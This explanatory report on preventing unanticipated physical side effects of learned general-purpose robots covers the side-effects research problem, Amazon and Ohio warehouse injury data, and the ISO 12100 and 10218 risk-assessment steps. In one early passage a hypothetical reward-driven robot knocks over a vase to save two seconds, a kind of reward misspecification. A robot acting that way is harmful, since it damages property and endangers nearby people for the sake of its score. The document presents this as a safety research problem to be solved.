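# Avoiding unanticipated physical side effects in general-purpose robots

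## What is a physical side effect, and why are general-purpose robots a harder case?

A physical side effect is a change that a robot causes to its surroundings, or to the people in them, that its task did not call for. Some side effects are harmless, and a few are welcome. A side effect is negative when people would object to it, such as a bruised wrist, a broken jar or a wet floor. Before switching on an industrial robot, the engineers who install it work through the ways that particular machine could hurt someone. Machine-learning researchers have instead asked how to give a machine an objective without making it ignore everything the objective leaves out. General-purpose robots are a problem for both groups because they follow new instructions and handle objects that no engineer chose for them.

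Suppose a packing bench in a warehouse holds a full mug of coffee, an aerosol can, an open box cutter and a parcel. A worker is packing orders an arm's length away. A supervisor tells a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a learned controller to clear the bench. Two minutes later the bench is empty. If the robot were scored only on whether it finished the task, it would get full marks, but the score would leave out what happened along the way and where the four objects ended up.

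Four kinds of side effect can accompany that success. One is injury by contact, as when the robot reaches for the parcel and its elbow swings out and hits the worker's wrist. Another is damage to objects, as when the gripper spills the mug over the parcel or squeezes the can until the valve bends. A third is a hazard left behind, which may hurt someone long after the robot has rolled away: coffee on the floor, the parcel standing in a walkway, or the cutter lying blade-out in a bin where the worker will reach without looking. The action that creates such a hazard can itself look perfectly safe. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) call these hazards "consequential" in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, which describes their program for screening commands before a robot carries them out.

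Side effects that change how people nearby must work are the hardest to notice. The worker learns to wait for the arms to pass, leans sideways to reach the tape, and loses a few minutes each morning looking for the cutter. An accident log would not record any of this, because nothing breaks and nobody is injured.

### Harm, hazard and side effect

ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for designing safe machinery (ISO, 2010), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard". The open blade on the bench is a hazard wherever it lies. When the worker's hand comes near it, there is a hazardous situation, and the harm is the cut. These definitions also cover harm that develops slowly, as it can for the worker who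 leans sideways all day. The standard gives an unhealthy posture as an example of a hazard that is present the whole time a machine runs.

The safety documents cited here all count injury to people as harm, but only some include damage to property. ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property, such as a soaked parcel, or to domestic animals or the environment. Its draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the exclusion but adds a note that the same assessment process can work equally well for damage to property. ISO's standard for personal care robots (2014) includes domestic animals and property where appropriate. The general guide that ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, use for writing safety standards counts damage to property or the environment as harm, in the wording reproduced by IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon.

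Machine-learning researchers define side effects relative to the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended effects when the agent operates in the open world. An agent is any system that chooses actions. Under this definition, a side effect can occur without an injury, even when no person is present.

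The two vocabularies differ in the case of the parcel. To clear the bench, the robot has to take the parcel off it, but it doesn't have to put the parcel on the shelf for returned goods. If it does and the parcel misses the evening truck, the worker has good reason to object, so this is a negative side effect. It is not a hazard, because a parcel on a shelf is very unlikely to injure anybody. Leaving the parcel in the walkway would be both a negative side effect and a hazard, since someone could trip over it.

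Some hazards are not side effects. The blade was open before the robot arrived, and the robot has to move its arm to do its job, so neither the open blade nor the moving arm is a side effect. A hazard analysis, a systematic search before use for the ways a system could cause harm, still has to cover both.

### The problem as researchers stated it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, the first of which is "avoiding negative side effects". It credits an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents", but later researchers took up the 2016 version.

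"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains side effects mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a formula that gives the system a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to earn as much reward as possible. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

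Suppose the designer awards 100 points for delivering the box and takes off one point per second. The straight path takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 90. Going around the vase takes 12 seconds and scores 88, so the robot takes the straight path to gain two points. It would do the same if the vase were a laptop, because the score depends only on delivering the box and the time taken.

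A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many kinds of "vase". The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every possible disruption. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense about the rest of the room", but nobody had written down the common-sense part. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general remedy, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is there to paint or to clean. That hope led to the penalty formulas of later research.

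"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not treat every side effect as bad, since there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes. It argues that an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse, because people have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they want them. That holds up fairly well on the packing bench, with one exception. The cutter is open, and everybody would want the robot to close it, even though nobody asked it to.

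A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, included one for irreversible side effects. Its robot example again involves a box and a vase, but the list of things to avoid also includes scratching furniture and bumping into humans. The machine-learning notion of a side effect has therefore included injury by contact almost from the start, although the vase gets most of the attention.

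All this was about machines that did not yet exist. The cleaning robot used as the recurring example in the 2016 paper was fictional, and Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

### From a fixed program to a learned policy

An engineer programs a conventional industrial arm to repeat one sequence of positions, with the same tool and the same kind of workpiece every time. Someone assessing the installation can therefore watch the entire job from behind a barrier and mark on the floor how far the arm reaches.

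A learned robot has a policy instead of the older machine's program. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. When the network takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements, engineers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the cycle in which such a model works. Sensors supply an observation, the model selects an action, a controller computes the motor commands, and the next observation shows what the action did. Nobody has written down the path to the mug. It depends on the images, the instruction and what the network has learned, so it will change if the worker slides the mug ten centimetres to the left.

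Such policies learn from demonstrations, simulated practice and feedback on real attempts. A policy that only copies demonstrations has no reward formula for a designer to get wrong, but the 2016 problem probably still arises through gaps in the demonstrations. For example, if no demonstration showed a full mug next to an open blade, the training didn't specify what the robot should do about the pair.

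Gao and colleagues list several difficulties of physical work that apply directly to the bench. A camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain; from the side, a full mug looks much like an empty one. A robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it. People and objects keep moving while the robot computes, so a target based on a camera image may be out of date by the time the hand gets there. A failed attempt can also leave the robot unable to continue its original plan, as when it drops the mug and spills the coffee.

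The number of possible cases is also a problem. The robot can take four objects off the bench in 24 different orders. If it has five places to put each one, there are 625 final arrangements, and so 15,000 ways to do a two-minute job. Swapping an object or rewording the instruction adds more. A competent analyst would cover thousands of these cases at once with a rule such as "no uncovered blade where a hand will reach", rather than check each one separately.

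But someone has to think of blades before a requirement can cover them. Obi and colleagues criticize methods that check a robot's plan against requirements engineers wrote beforehand, because such a check catches only what the engineers thought of. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that side effects are typically difficult to identify at design time when they don't stop the robot from finishing its task. None of the mishaps at the packing bench stops the robot from finishing its task.

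### What such robots do at work in late 2026

Robots as versatile as the one at the bench are still rare in workplaces, and much robot work is still one job repeated. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from trailers and containers, and its worldwide fleet handles about 800,000 cases a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved a little over 100,000 totes in total at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*. The Stretch fleet handles about that many cases in a day.

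Learned controllers have nevertheless reached paying customers. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the warehouse-robot company Nomagic runs a VLA in live warehouses and says it halved the number of times people had to step in because of something the robot did. This suggests better reliability but is weaker evidence about side effects, since a parcel on the wrong shelf may prompt no intervention. *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a robot from the German company Sereact picks products without prior training on them at the Swiss logistics firm MS Direct.

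Amazon has about a million robots, according to Łysoń (2026) in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*. A December 2026 news item in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported that 500 of them, or about one in two thousand, were running Amazon's new 62-billion-parameter robot-control model. Amazon has also shown a warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*.

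A robot that has been shown publicly may not be in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, as one of Amazon's newest operations technologies in October 2025, but the company had stopped using it by February 2026. GXO's plan for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years also calls for caution because it depends on successful trials (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

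Even so, more robots are being used around the public. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported by HumanoidMegaHub, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Visitors to those places have had no safety briefing. The range of tasks robots can do is also widening. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) described how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. A safety assessor would probably not have anticipated this use of the arm.

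### Unanticipated and unforeseeable

A side effect that the designer did not think of is unanticipated, but it is unforeseeable only if nobody could have thought of it. The safety profession defines foreseeability fairly broadly. In *Health and safety keywords*, a glossary from the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), the definition includes anything that could realistically happen and excludes only "the fanciful or bizarre".

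A side effect can be foreseeable and still go unanticipated. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues, who retell the case, write that the problem came to light only after the product went on sale in Asia. The designers had evidently not anticipated it. But sleeping on the floor is ordinary in many Korean homes, and the designers could have foreseen the danger by asking a few Korean customers where they slept.

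Machine safety standards draw a similar boundary. The draft revision of ISO 12100 requires designers to consider misuse that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" and excludes other misuse from the assessment, except for cyberattacks. A worker leaving a box cutter open on a bench is a clear example of such predictable behaviour.

If most harmful side effects are merely unanticipated, a wider search involving the right people should find them before the robot starts. If many are unforeseeable, no list will contain them, and the case for a general limit on unneeded change becomes much stronger. Purely unforeseeable side effects are surprisingly hard to think of. Suppose the mug's handle snaps in the gripper because of a hidden crack. Nobody could have predicted that this mug would break that afternoon, but anyone could have predicted that a robot handling mugs all year would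 eventually break one over somebody's feet.

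## What do injury records say about robots in warehouses?

If a robot drops a mug on somebody's foot, the injury may appear in an official record, but if the robot only breaks the mug, the accident almost certainly won't. In the United States, the record can be an insurance claim, an entry in the employer's injury log, a report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or, if the worker dies, an entry in a national census of deaths at work. These records describe injuries from factory robots fairly well, and most of those injuries come from contact with equipment. In warehouses, the better-documented harm is strain in people who work at the robots' pace, and Amazon and its critics disagree about how large that harm is.

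### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of claims involving robots. The researchers, most of whom work for the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used records from the Ohio state bureau that insures employers against the cost of workplace injuries. They searched for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and found 2,399 possible cases. The study included 1,076 of these after three reviewers read the short description of each one. About 85% of the included cases were fairly minor, with at most seven days off work.

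| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion or bodily reaction | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Fall, slip or trip | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Harmful substance or environment | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Transport incident | 11 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Fire or explosion | 2 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Other or unknown | 11 | 1.0% | 0.7% |

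"Robot-related" is a broad label. It includes overexertion claims from people who hurt their backs lifting robot parts or strained a muscle feeding a machine all day. In 202 of the 1,076 claims, the robot had no power, so it wasn't moving itself. In 165, the worker struck an object rather than being struck by one. The high cost of falls also needs careful interpretation, because five falls on construction jobs account for about half of it.

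Only 64 claims, or 5.9%, involved mobile robots. In one, an automated vehicle ran over the hand of a worker reaching underneath it for a safety switch. Transport, warehousing and utilities together produced four claims in 20 years, which cost $3,406 in total.

Four is almost certainly too low for warehouses, because Suresh and colleagues sorted claims by the employer's industry. An agency worker hurt in a warehouse counts under services. Temporary-help agencies had 114 claims, of which 98 came from people working in manufacturing. The other 16 could have happened anywhere else, including warehouses. A retailer's distribution centre may count as retail, and wholesale and retail trade had 58 claims. Sorting by industry can make a large difference. According to a 2023 safety update from Amazon, Walmart, Target and Costco report almost all their injuries to OSHA under codes other than warehousing.

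Self-insurance probably leaves a larger gap in the data. An Ohio employer that can show it has enough money may pay its workers' claims itself instead of buying insurance from the state, and most very large employers do. The bureau insures only about two thirds of the state's workers. Companies that can afford thousands of warehouse robots can usually afford to self-insure, so the study may not include Ohio's largest robot fleets.

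The yearly number of claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some firms. The number of claims can also fall because factories employ fewer people or because big firms leave the state fund. The study classifies 76% of claims as "collaborative", but the safety standards for collaborative arms date from 2012 and 2016, so for much of the period the label probably describes people who shared a task or a space with an ordinary industrial robot.

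Suresh and colleagues cite two national counts that cover only the worst cases. One found 77 robot-related incidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year. Employers file these reports when a worker is hospitalized or loses a limb or an eye, so a sprained back would not normally appear. The other count, from the census of workplace deaths, found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Most of those workers died when something struck or crushed them. Neither count has enough detail about the type of robot or its operating conditions to distinguish a welding arm from a machine that fetches parcels.

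### Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses

Amazon offers a better comparison, because some of its warehouses have robots and others do not. Most of the robots are wheeled units that carry whole shelves to a person standing at a workstation. In warehouses without robots, workers walk to the shelves, sometimes covering 10 to 20 miles a day, according to Anway, a law student who reviewed the early evidence for the labour-law site OnLabor.

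Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Their data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020 (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Severe injuries are those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*).

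The effect of those two percentages on total injuries depends on a site's initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. At a traditional site with five severe and two non-severe injuries per 100 workers, robots would change those rates to 3.0 and 3.5, lowering the total from 7.0 to about 6.5. If the site started with two severe and five non-severe injuries, the total would rise to about 10. The total would stay the same if the site started with roughly one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

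Comparing injury rates at robotic and traditional warehouses would mix the effect of robots with every other difference between the sites. The working-paper version by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) lists a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences. Suppose injuries rise by three per 100 workers at robotic sites over some period and by one at traditional sites. Subtracting one rise from the other leaves two. Because each site is compared with itself over time, permanent features such as the local labour market drop out. A further subtraction, using a comparison that robots should not affect, removes other trends that differ between the two groups. This is much better than comparing averages, but Amazon did not assign robots to buildings at random, so the published abstract describes an association.

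The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, analysed the injury data that Amazon files with OSHA. Its *Primed for Pain* (2021) compares "sortable" fulfilment centres, which ship small and medium-sized items, with and without robots. In 2019 the sites with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, about 55% more than the 5.1 at sites without them. Robotic sites had the higher rate in every year from 2017 to 2020. Engadget reported that the investigative outlet Reveal had earlier found a 50% gap for 2016 to 2019. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020), Amazon disputed Reveal's use of "serious" and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers.

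### How much of the conflict comes from definitions?

OSHA requires employers to record any work injury that needs more than first aid. Lost-time injuries keep the worker at home, light-duty injuries put the worker on restricted or lighter work, and the rest do neither. The Strategic Organizing Center calls both lost-time and light-duty injuries serious, while the economists call an injury severe only if the worker misses work. A packer who strains a wrist and spends two weeks scanning labels has a "serious" injury by the Center's definition but a "non-severe" one by the economists'.

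The coalition's own breakdown for 2021 suggests that this accounts for much of the disagreement. The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* (2022) covers 55 sortable sites with robots and 14 without. Lost-time cases ran at 1.6 per 100 workers at the robotic sites and 1.5 at the others, which is practically no difference. Light-duty cases ran at 4.9 and 3.5. Nearly all of the extra "serious" injuries at robotic sites in 2021 were thus of a kind that the economists would have put in the other column. (The text describes the totals of 7.3 and 5.7 as serious-injury rates, but they also include the cases with neither lost time nor light duty.)

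The same breakdown, however, does not fit the economists' result very well. If robots cut severe injuries by 40%, the lost-time rate at robotic sites should have been well below 1.5, but it was slightly above.

The 2019 figures are harder still to reconcile. Let *L* and *D* be the lost-time and light-duty rates at the sites without robots, so that *L* + *D* = 5.1. By the economists' percentages, the combined rate at robotic sites should be about 0.6*L* + 1.77*D*. To reach the coalition's 7.9, *D* would have to be about 4.1 and *L* about 1.0, or four light-duty cases for every lost-time case. Across the company in 2019, there were 12,053 lost-time cases and only 6,475 light-duty cases. With that mix, the formula gives 5.1, the same rate as at the sites without robots. This is a rough test, since it applies an average over several years to a single year. Still, definitions alone could explain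 a gap of 55% only if the non-robotic warehouses had a very unusual mix of injuries.

Part of the remainder probably comes from differences between the buildings. The coalition pooled injuries and hours for each group of sites and did not adjust for building age or staff experience. According to Amazon, people tend to get hurt more often in their first few months on the job, so a group of newly opened robotic sites full of new hires would have a higher injury rate even if the robots added no risk.

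Amazon's light-duty programme could also distort the economists' results. The programme began in 2018 and let injured people return to easier work instead of staying at home. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated that the share of "serious" injuries recorded as lost time fell from 78% in 2017 to 44% in 2020. Some of the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones could therefore be the same injuries recorded in a different category, but only if robotic sites took up the programme earlier or more fully than other sites.

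Amazon reports the opposite of the coalition's result. It says that in 2022, sites without robots had 18% more recordable injuries and 21% more lost-time injuries than robotic sites. However, Amazon does not limit the comparison to warehouses for small and medium-sized goods. If the sites without robots include warehouses for heavy or bulky items, they might have more injuries for that reason alone.

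| Comparison | Years | Injuries at robotic sites, relative to non-robotic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe 40% lower; non-severe 77% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | Lost-time and light-duty together 55% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2021 | Lost-time 7% higher; light-duty 40% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable 15% lower; lost-time 17% lower |

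There is reasonably good evidence that lighter injuries were more common at robotic sites up to 2021, because both the economists' adjusted estimates and the coalition's raw rates show it. The fall in severe injuries is less certain. These figures don't show whether the pattern reversed in 2022 or whether Amazon compared a different set of buildings.

### Keeping up with the robots

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. Such injuries increased most sharply at robotic sites during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. The team also read thousands of online posts by warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some also reported picking targets two to three times those at traditional sites, according to George Mason University. Anway, citing The New York Times, reports a rise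 from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400, which leaves a worker at most 12 seconds for each item.

In March 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse workers who missed their productivity targets, and it brought back a revised version of the targets in October. The Strategic Organizing Center found that total injury rates that year were still higher at robotic sites than at non-robotic ones, but only by 14%. This fits the idea that quotas drive much of the gap, but doesn't prove it, since the pandemic also changed much else about warehouse work.

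Other evidence on pace is suggestive but weaker. The Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023) reports a national survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, in which 41% said they had been injured there, as did 53% of those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time. But people who have been hurt may be more inclined to remember the pressure. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* counts 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before. Because people work longer hours in sale weeks, the count would have risen somewhat even if each hour had been just as safe.

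If pace is the cause, this is the same kind of side effect that the worker at the packing bench suffered when the robot changed how she had to reach and wait. Engineers could cut the collision rate to zero, and the people who work with the robot could still develop bad shoulders. It is also debatable whether the injuries result from the robot or the quota. Anway calls the monitoring and the strict break times management choices, and a manager could presumably install the same robots with a lower quota.

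### The latest figures from Amazon and its critics

Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing was 16% lower in 2025 than in 2024, and 39% lower than in 2019. Its lost-time rate was flat compared with 2024 but 79% lower than in 2019. Strains and sprains made up about 57% of injuries in the company's 2024 figures.

Critics describe 2024 as a failure for Amazon. The company recorded 39,062 injuries in the United States that year, or 6.0 per 100 full-time workers, according to the Strategic Organizing Center. That rate was about 10% lower than the 2020 rate of 6.6, but Amazon had promised to halve its rate by 2025.

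These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different years. The coalition measures progress from 2020, when Amazon had relaxed its quotas for most of the year. Amazon measures from 2019, when the injury rate was 9.0. By the coalition's own numbers, the rate fell by a third from 2019 to 2024.

The large drop in lost-time injuries may overstate how much safer the work became. Between 2019 and 2024, Amazon's lost-time rate fell from about 5.1 to 1.2 per 100 workers, but its light-duty rate rose from 2.7 to 4.5. The combined rate fell by a little over a quarter, from 7.8 to about 5.7. Some of the drop in lost-time injuries is therefore likely due to injured people doing light work when they would once have stayed at home, which may well be better for them but does not mean fewer people were injured.

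The two sides also choose different companies to compare Amazon with. The Strategic Organizing Center puts the 2024 rate of lost-time and light-duty cases at 5.9 per 100 in Amazon's warehouses and 3.0 in all other US warehouses. Amazon objects that such averages leave out Walmart, Target and Costco. With those three added, it calculated that in 2022 its rate for all recordable injuries was 6.96, above its peers' average of 5.72, while its lost-time rate was 1.11, well below their average of 2.68. The Center objects that Amazon likes to compare itself with the official average for warehouses of 1,000 or more employees, where Amazon accounts for 79% of the jobs.

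These company-wide rates don't isolate the effect of robots. Over the same years, Amazon's fleet of mobile robots grew from thousands to more than 750,000, but the company also opened hundreds of buildings, introduced height-adjustable tables and job rotation, and began to require safety shoes, after which toe fractures fell by 81%. A falling injury rate over this period could mean that robots made work safer, but it could equally mean that safety shoes and light duty outweighed some harm from the robots.

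### What the records leave out

Injury records also miss some injuries. Workers may not file claims because they fear retaliation or find the system confusing, as Suresh and colleagues point out. In December 2024, the US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labour matters, accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary, the committee alleged that on-site clinics failed to refer people to outside doctors, which can keep an injury out of the official log. Amazon had said in its 2023 update that employees may seek outside care at any time and that its clinic staff may not discourage them. Under-recording of this kind would affect minor strains more than broken legs, and minor strains are where the robotic and traditional sites seem to differ.

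These records don't include property damage. If the robot at the packing bench crushed the aerosol can and soaked the parcel, the warehouse might log a damaged order, but it wouldn't report the incident to OSHA. The records also leave out near misses, even though safety engineers would want to know about them. A robot arm could pass a centimetre from someone's face 49 times and leave no entry until it made contact on the 50th.

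The records also have no field for the kind of controller. For 55% of claims, the Ohio reviewers could not even determine whether the robot was in a cage, and for a third they could not determine whether it had power. A few sentences written after an accident will rarely mention whether an engineer programmed the motion or a neural network produced it, and an accident such as a dropped box looks much the same in either case.

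Injury records are even less informative about humanoids and learned robots, because most of the data are too old. The Ohio data and the economists' study both stop in 2020, the severe injury count in 2022 and the count of deaths in 2017, so none of them covers the machines that reached workplaces in 2025 and 2026. Amazon's 2025 rates cover part of that period, but they combine every cause of injury in the company. Public reports of humanoids hurting people at work seem to be scarce so far, but this is weak evidence of safety because there are still few such robots and employers have little reason to publicise minor injuries.

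The most serious gap is the lack of data on exposure, the hours people spend within a robot's reach. Factories worldwide now have 5 million robots (The Robot Report, *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide*, 2026), but a robot that welds behind a fence adds no exposure. Without those hours, four claims in Ohio could mean that warehouse robots were very safe or that very few people worked near one.

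Operators could feasibly collect better data. If robots work beside people for *n* hours without injuring anyone, the true injury rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. OSHA's rates use 200,000 hours, which is a year's work for 100 people. An operator would therefore need about 600,000 hours beside people with no injuries to show that a new robot adds less than one injury per 100 workers a year. The 1,000 humanoids that GXO may deploy, according to Robotics & Automation News, could log that many in about four months if each worked 2,000 hours a year with somebody always nearby. The same fleet would need 15 years without a fatal accident to show that the robots kill fewer than one person per 10 million hours, which is one death a year among 5,000 full-time workers.

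## How do industrial safety standards find hazards before a robot starts work?

A new robot has no accident record, so its installers must look for dangers before it hurts anyone. The international standard ISO 12100 gives a general procedure for doing this with any machine, and ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots. An engineer who follows both should find most of the dangers at the packing bench, if someone can say in advance what the robot will do there and which objects it will handle.

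### The five steps of ISO 12100

Under ISO 12100, the designer sets the limits of the machine, identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides whether that risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. The first four steps make up the risk assessment. ISO's October 2025 draft revision keeps these steps and adds material on artificial intelligence and cyberattacks. BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) is a later draft.

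The limits describe the machine, its use and its surroundings. They cover the machine's purpose, how far it moves, how long its parts last, what materials it handles and how people might foreseeably misuse it. They also cover the people nearby, including their training, strength, eyesight and dominant hand. Visitors and children are included if they could realistically come close. For a machine that uses AI, the draft adds limits such as the type of training data.

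At the packing bench, a usable set of limits would be "the robot moves four named objects to four fixed places while one trained packer works beside it". "The robot clears benches" would be too vague, because the benches could have anything on them.

Next, the designer lists the tasks that people carry out on or near the machine in every phase of its life, from transport and installation to scrapping. The draft names 15 tasks as a minimum, including programming, clearing jams, restarting after an unplanned stop and cleaning. For each task, the designer considers the machine both working normally and malfunctioning. The causes of malfunction include a power cut, a software error, a workpiece of the wrong size and, in the draft's new wording, "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI.

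The search for hazards should also cover predictable human behaviour. Workers choose the easiest way to do a task, act on reflex and feel pressure to keep a machine running. The packer may well reach under a moving arm to grab the tape.

An annex to the draft helps with this search by sorting hazards into ten groups, including mechanical, thermal, chemical and ergonomic, and pairing their origins with possible consequences. But a 2006 draft of ISO's practical guidance warns that no checklist can be complete and that inexperienced teams may rely on one too heavily. The guidance describes two ways to search. A top-down search starts with an injury, such as a cut, and works back to whatever could cause it. A bottom-up search starts with something going wrong, such as a gripper losing its hold, and traces the consequences. The bottom-up search can be more thorough but can also take far too long.

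The same guidance recommends a team that includes people who have operated or maintained such machines. It treats hazard identification as the most important step, because nobody can reduce a risk they haven't found.

### Judging and reducing the risk

Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid or limit the harm.

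Suppose the robot drops the open box cutter into a bin of packing supplies. The harm could be serious, because a blade can sever a tendon. The packer reaches into the bin dozens of times a day and wouldn't see the blade in time, so the risk is high even if the robot makes this mistake only once a week. If the robot left the cutter in plain view on the bench, the possible injury would be just as bad, but the packer would be much more likely to avoid it.

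Assessors often combine such judgements in a matrix or a points score. The result can look more exact than it is, since two competent people could easily disagree about how often a robot will misplace a cutter. ISO advises putting effort into reducing risks instead of estimating them with absolute precision. It also warns against treating a lack of accidents as proof of low risk, which is sound advice for new robots because injury records show so little about them.

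The draft defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under society's current values, with legal requirements as a minimum. No single number marks this level. In practice, a risk is usually tolerable once further feasible measures would make little difference.

If the risk is still too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order:

1. Change the design to remove the hazard or make it less dangerous, for example by replacing the box cutter with one whose blade retracts by itself.
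2. Add safeguards, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close.
3. Tell people about the remaining risk through instructions, warnings and training.

The order reflects how well each kind of measure tends to last. A retracting blade keeps working when everyone is tired, whereas safeguards can fail and people may ignore warnings. People also bypass safeguards that get in their way, and the assessor has to consider that temptation. For example, if a sensor stops the robot each time the packer leans over for the tape, someone will eventually cover the sensor.

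Each new measure can also create a new hazard. A fence between the packer and the robot might force the packer to twist to reach the parcels, so the designer has to repeat the steps with the fence in place.

### What ISO 10218 adds for robots

ISO 10218 has two parts because a robot's maker usually doesn't know what job the robot will do. Under Part 1, the maker assesses the arm and its controls. Under Part 2, the integrator, who turns the arm into a working installation, assesses the whole robot application: the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the international group that revised the standard, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a company that buys an arm and sets it up itself has to meet the integrator's requirements.

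The division matters because a light, rounded arm at the packing bench may be fairly harmless when its gripper is empty but becomes dangerous when the gripper holds an open cutter. For this reason, the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to an application, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions.

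| Subject | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What the integrator assesses | Robot system | Robot application, including workpieces and task program |
| Method of risk assessment | Described in ISO 10218 itself | ISO 12100 |
| Tasks the integrator must consider | 10 | 22, including software integration and disposal |
| Safety functions required in the robot | A few | More than 20 |
| Limits on contact with people | No detailed limits; ISO published them separately in 2016 | Included for 29 body regions |
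| Cyberattacks | Not covered | Threat assessment required |

The 2025 edition also explicitly includes hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Hartmann and colleagues list as a new principle in Part 1.

The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). How much the standard changed is debatable. Hartmann and colleagues call the revision a generational overhaul, but they also note that leading manufacturers already followed many of the new requirements. Nelson Shea describes the main conceptual change as making implied requirements explicit. For instance, the 2011 edition never stated a safety factor for lifting, but customers were unlikely to buy a robot that couldn't lift its load.

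The same applies to workpieces. Careful readers of the 2011 edition would already have considered them, but an integrator now has less excuse for leaving the mug out of an assessment of the arm and gripper.

### Safety functions and their reliability

A safety function is a control function whose failure can immediately raise the risk to people. Examples include stopping the arm when someone approaches and keeping its speed below a set limit. Choosing which object to pick up first is usually not a safety function.

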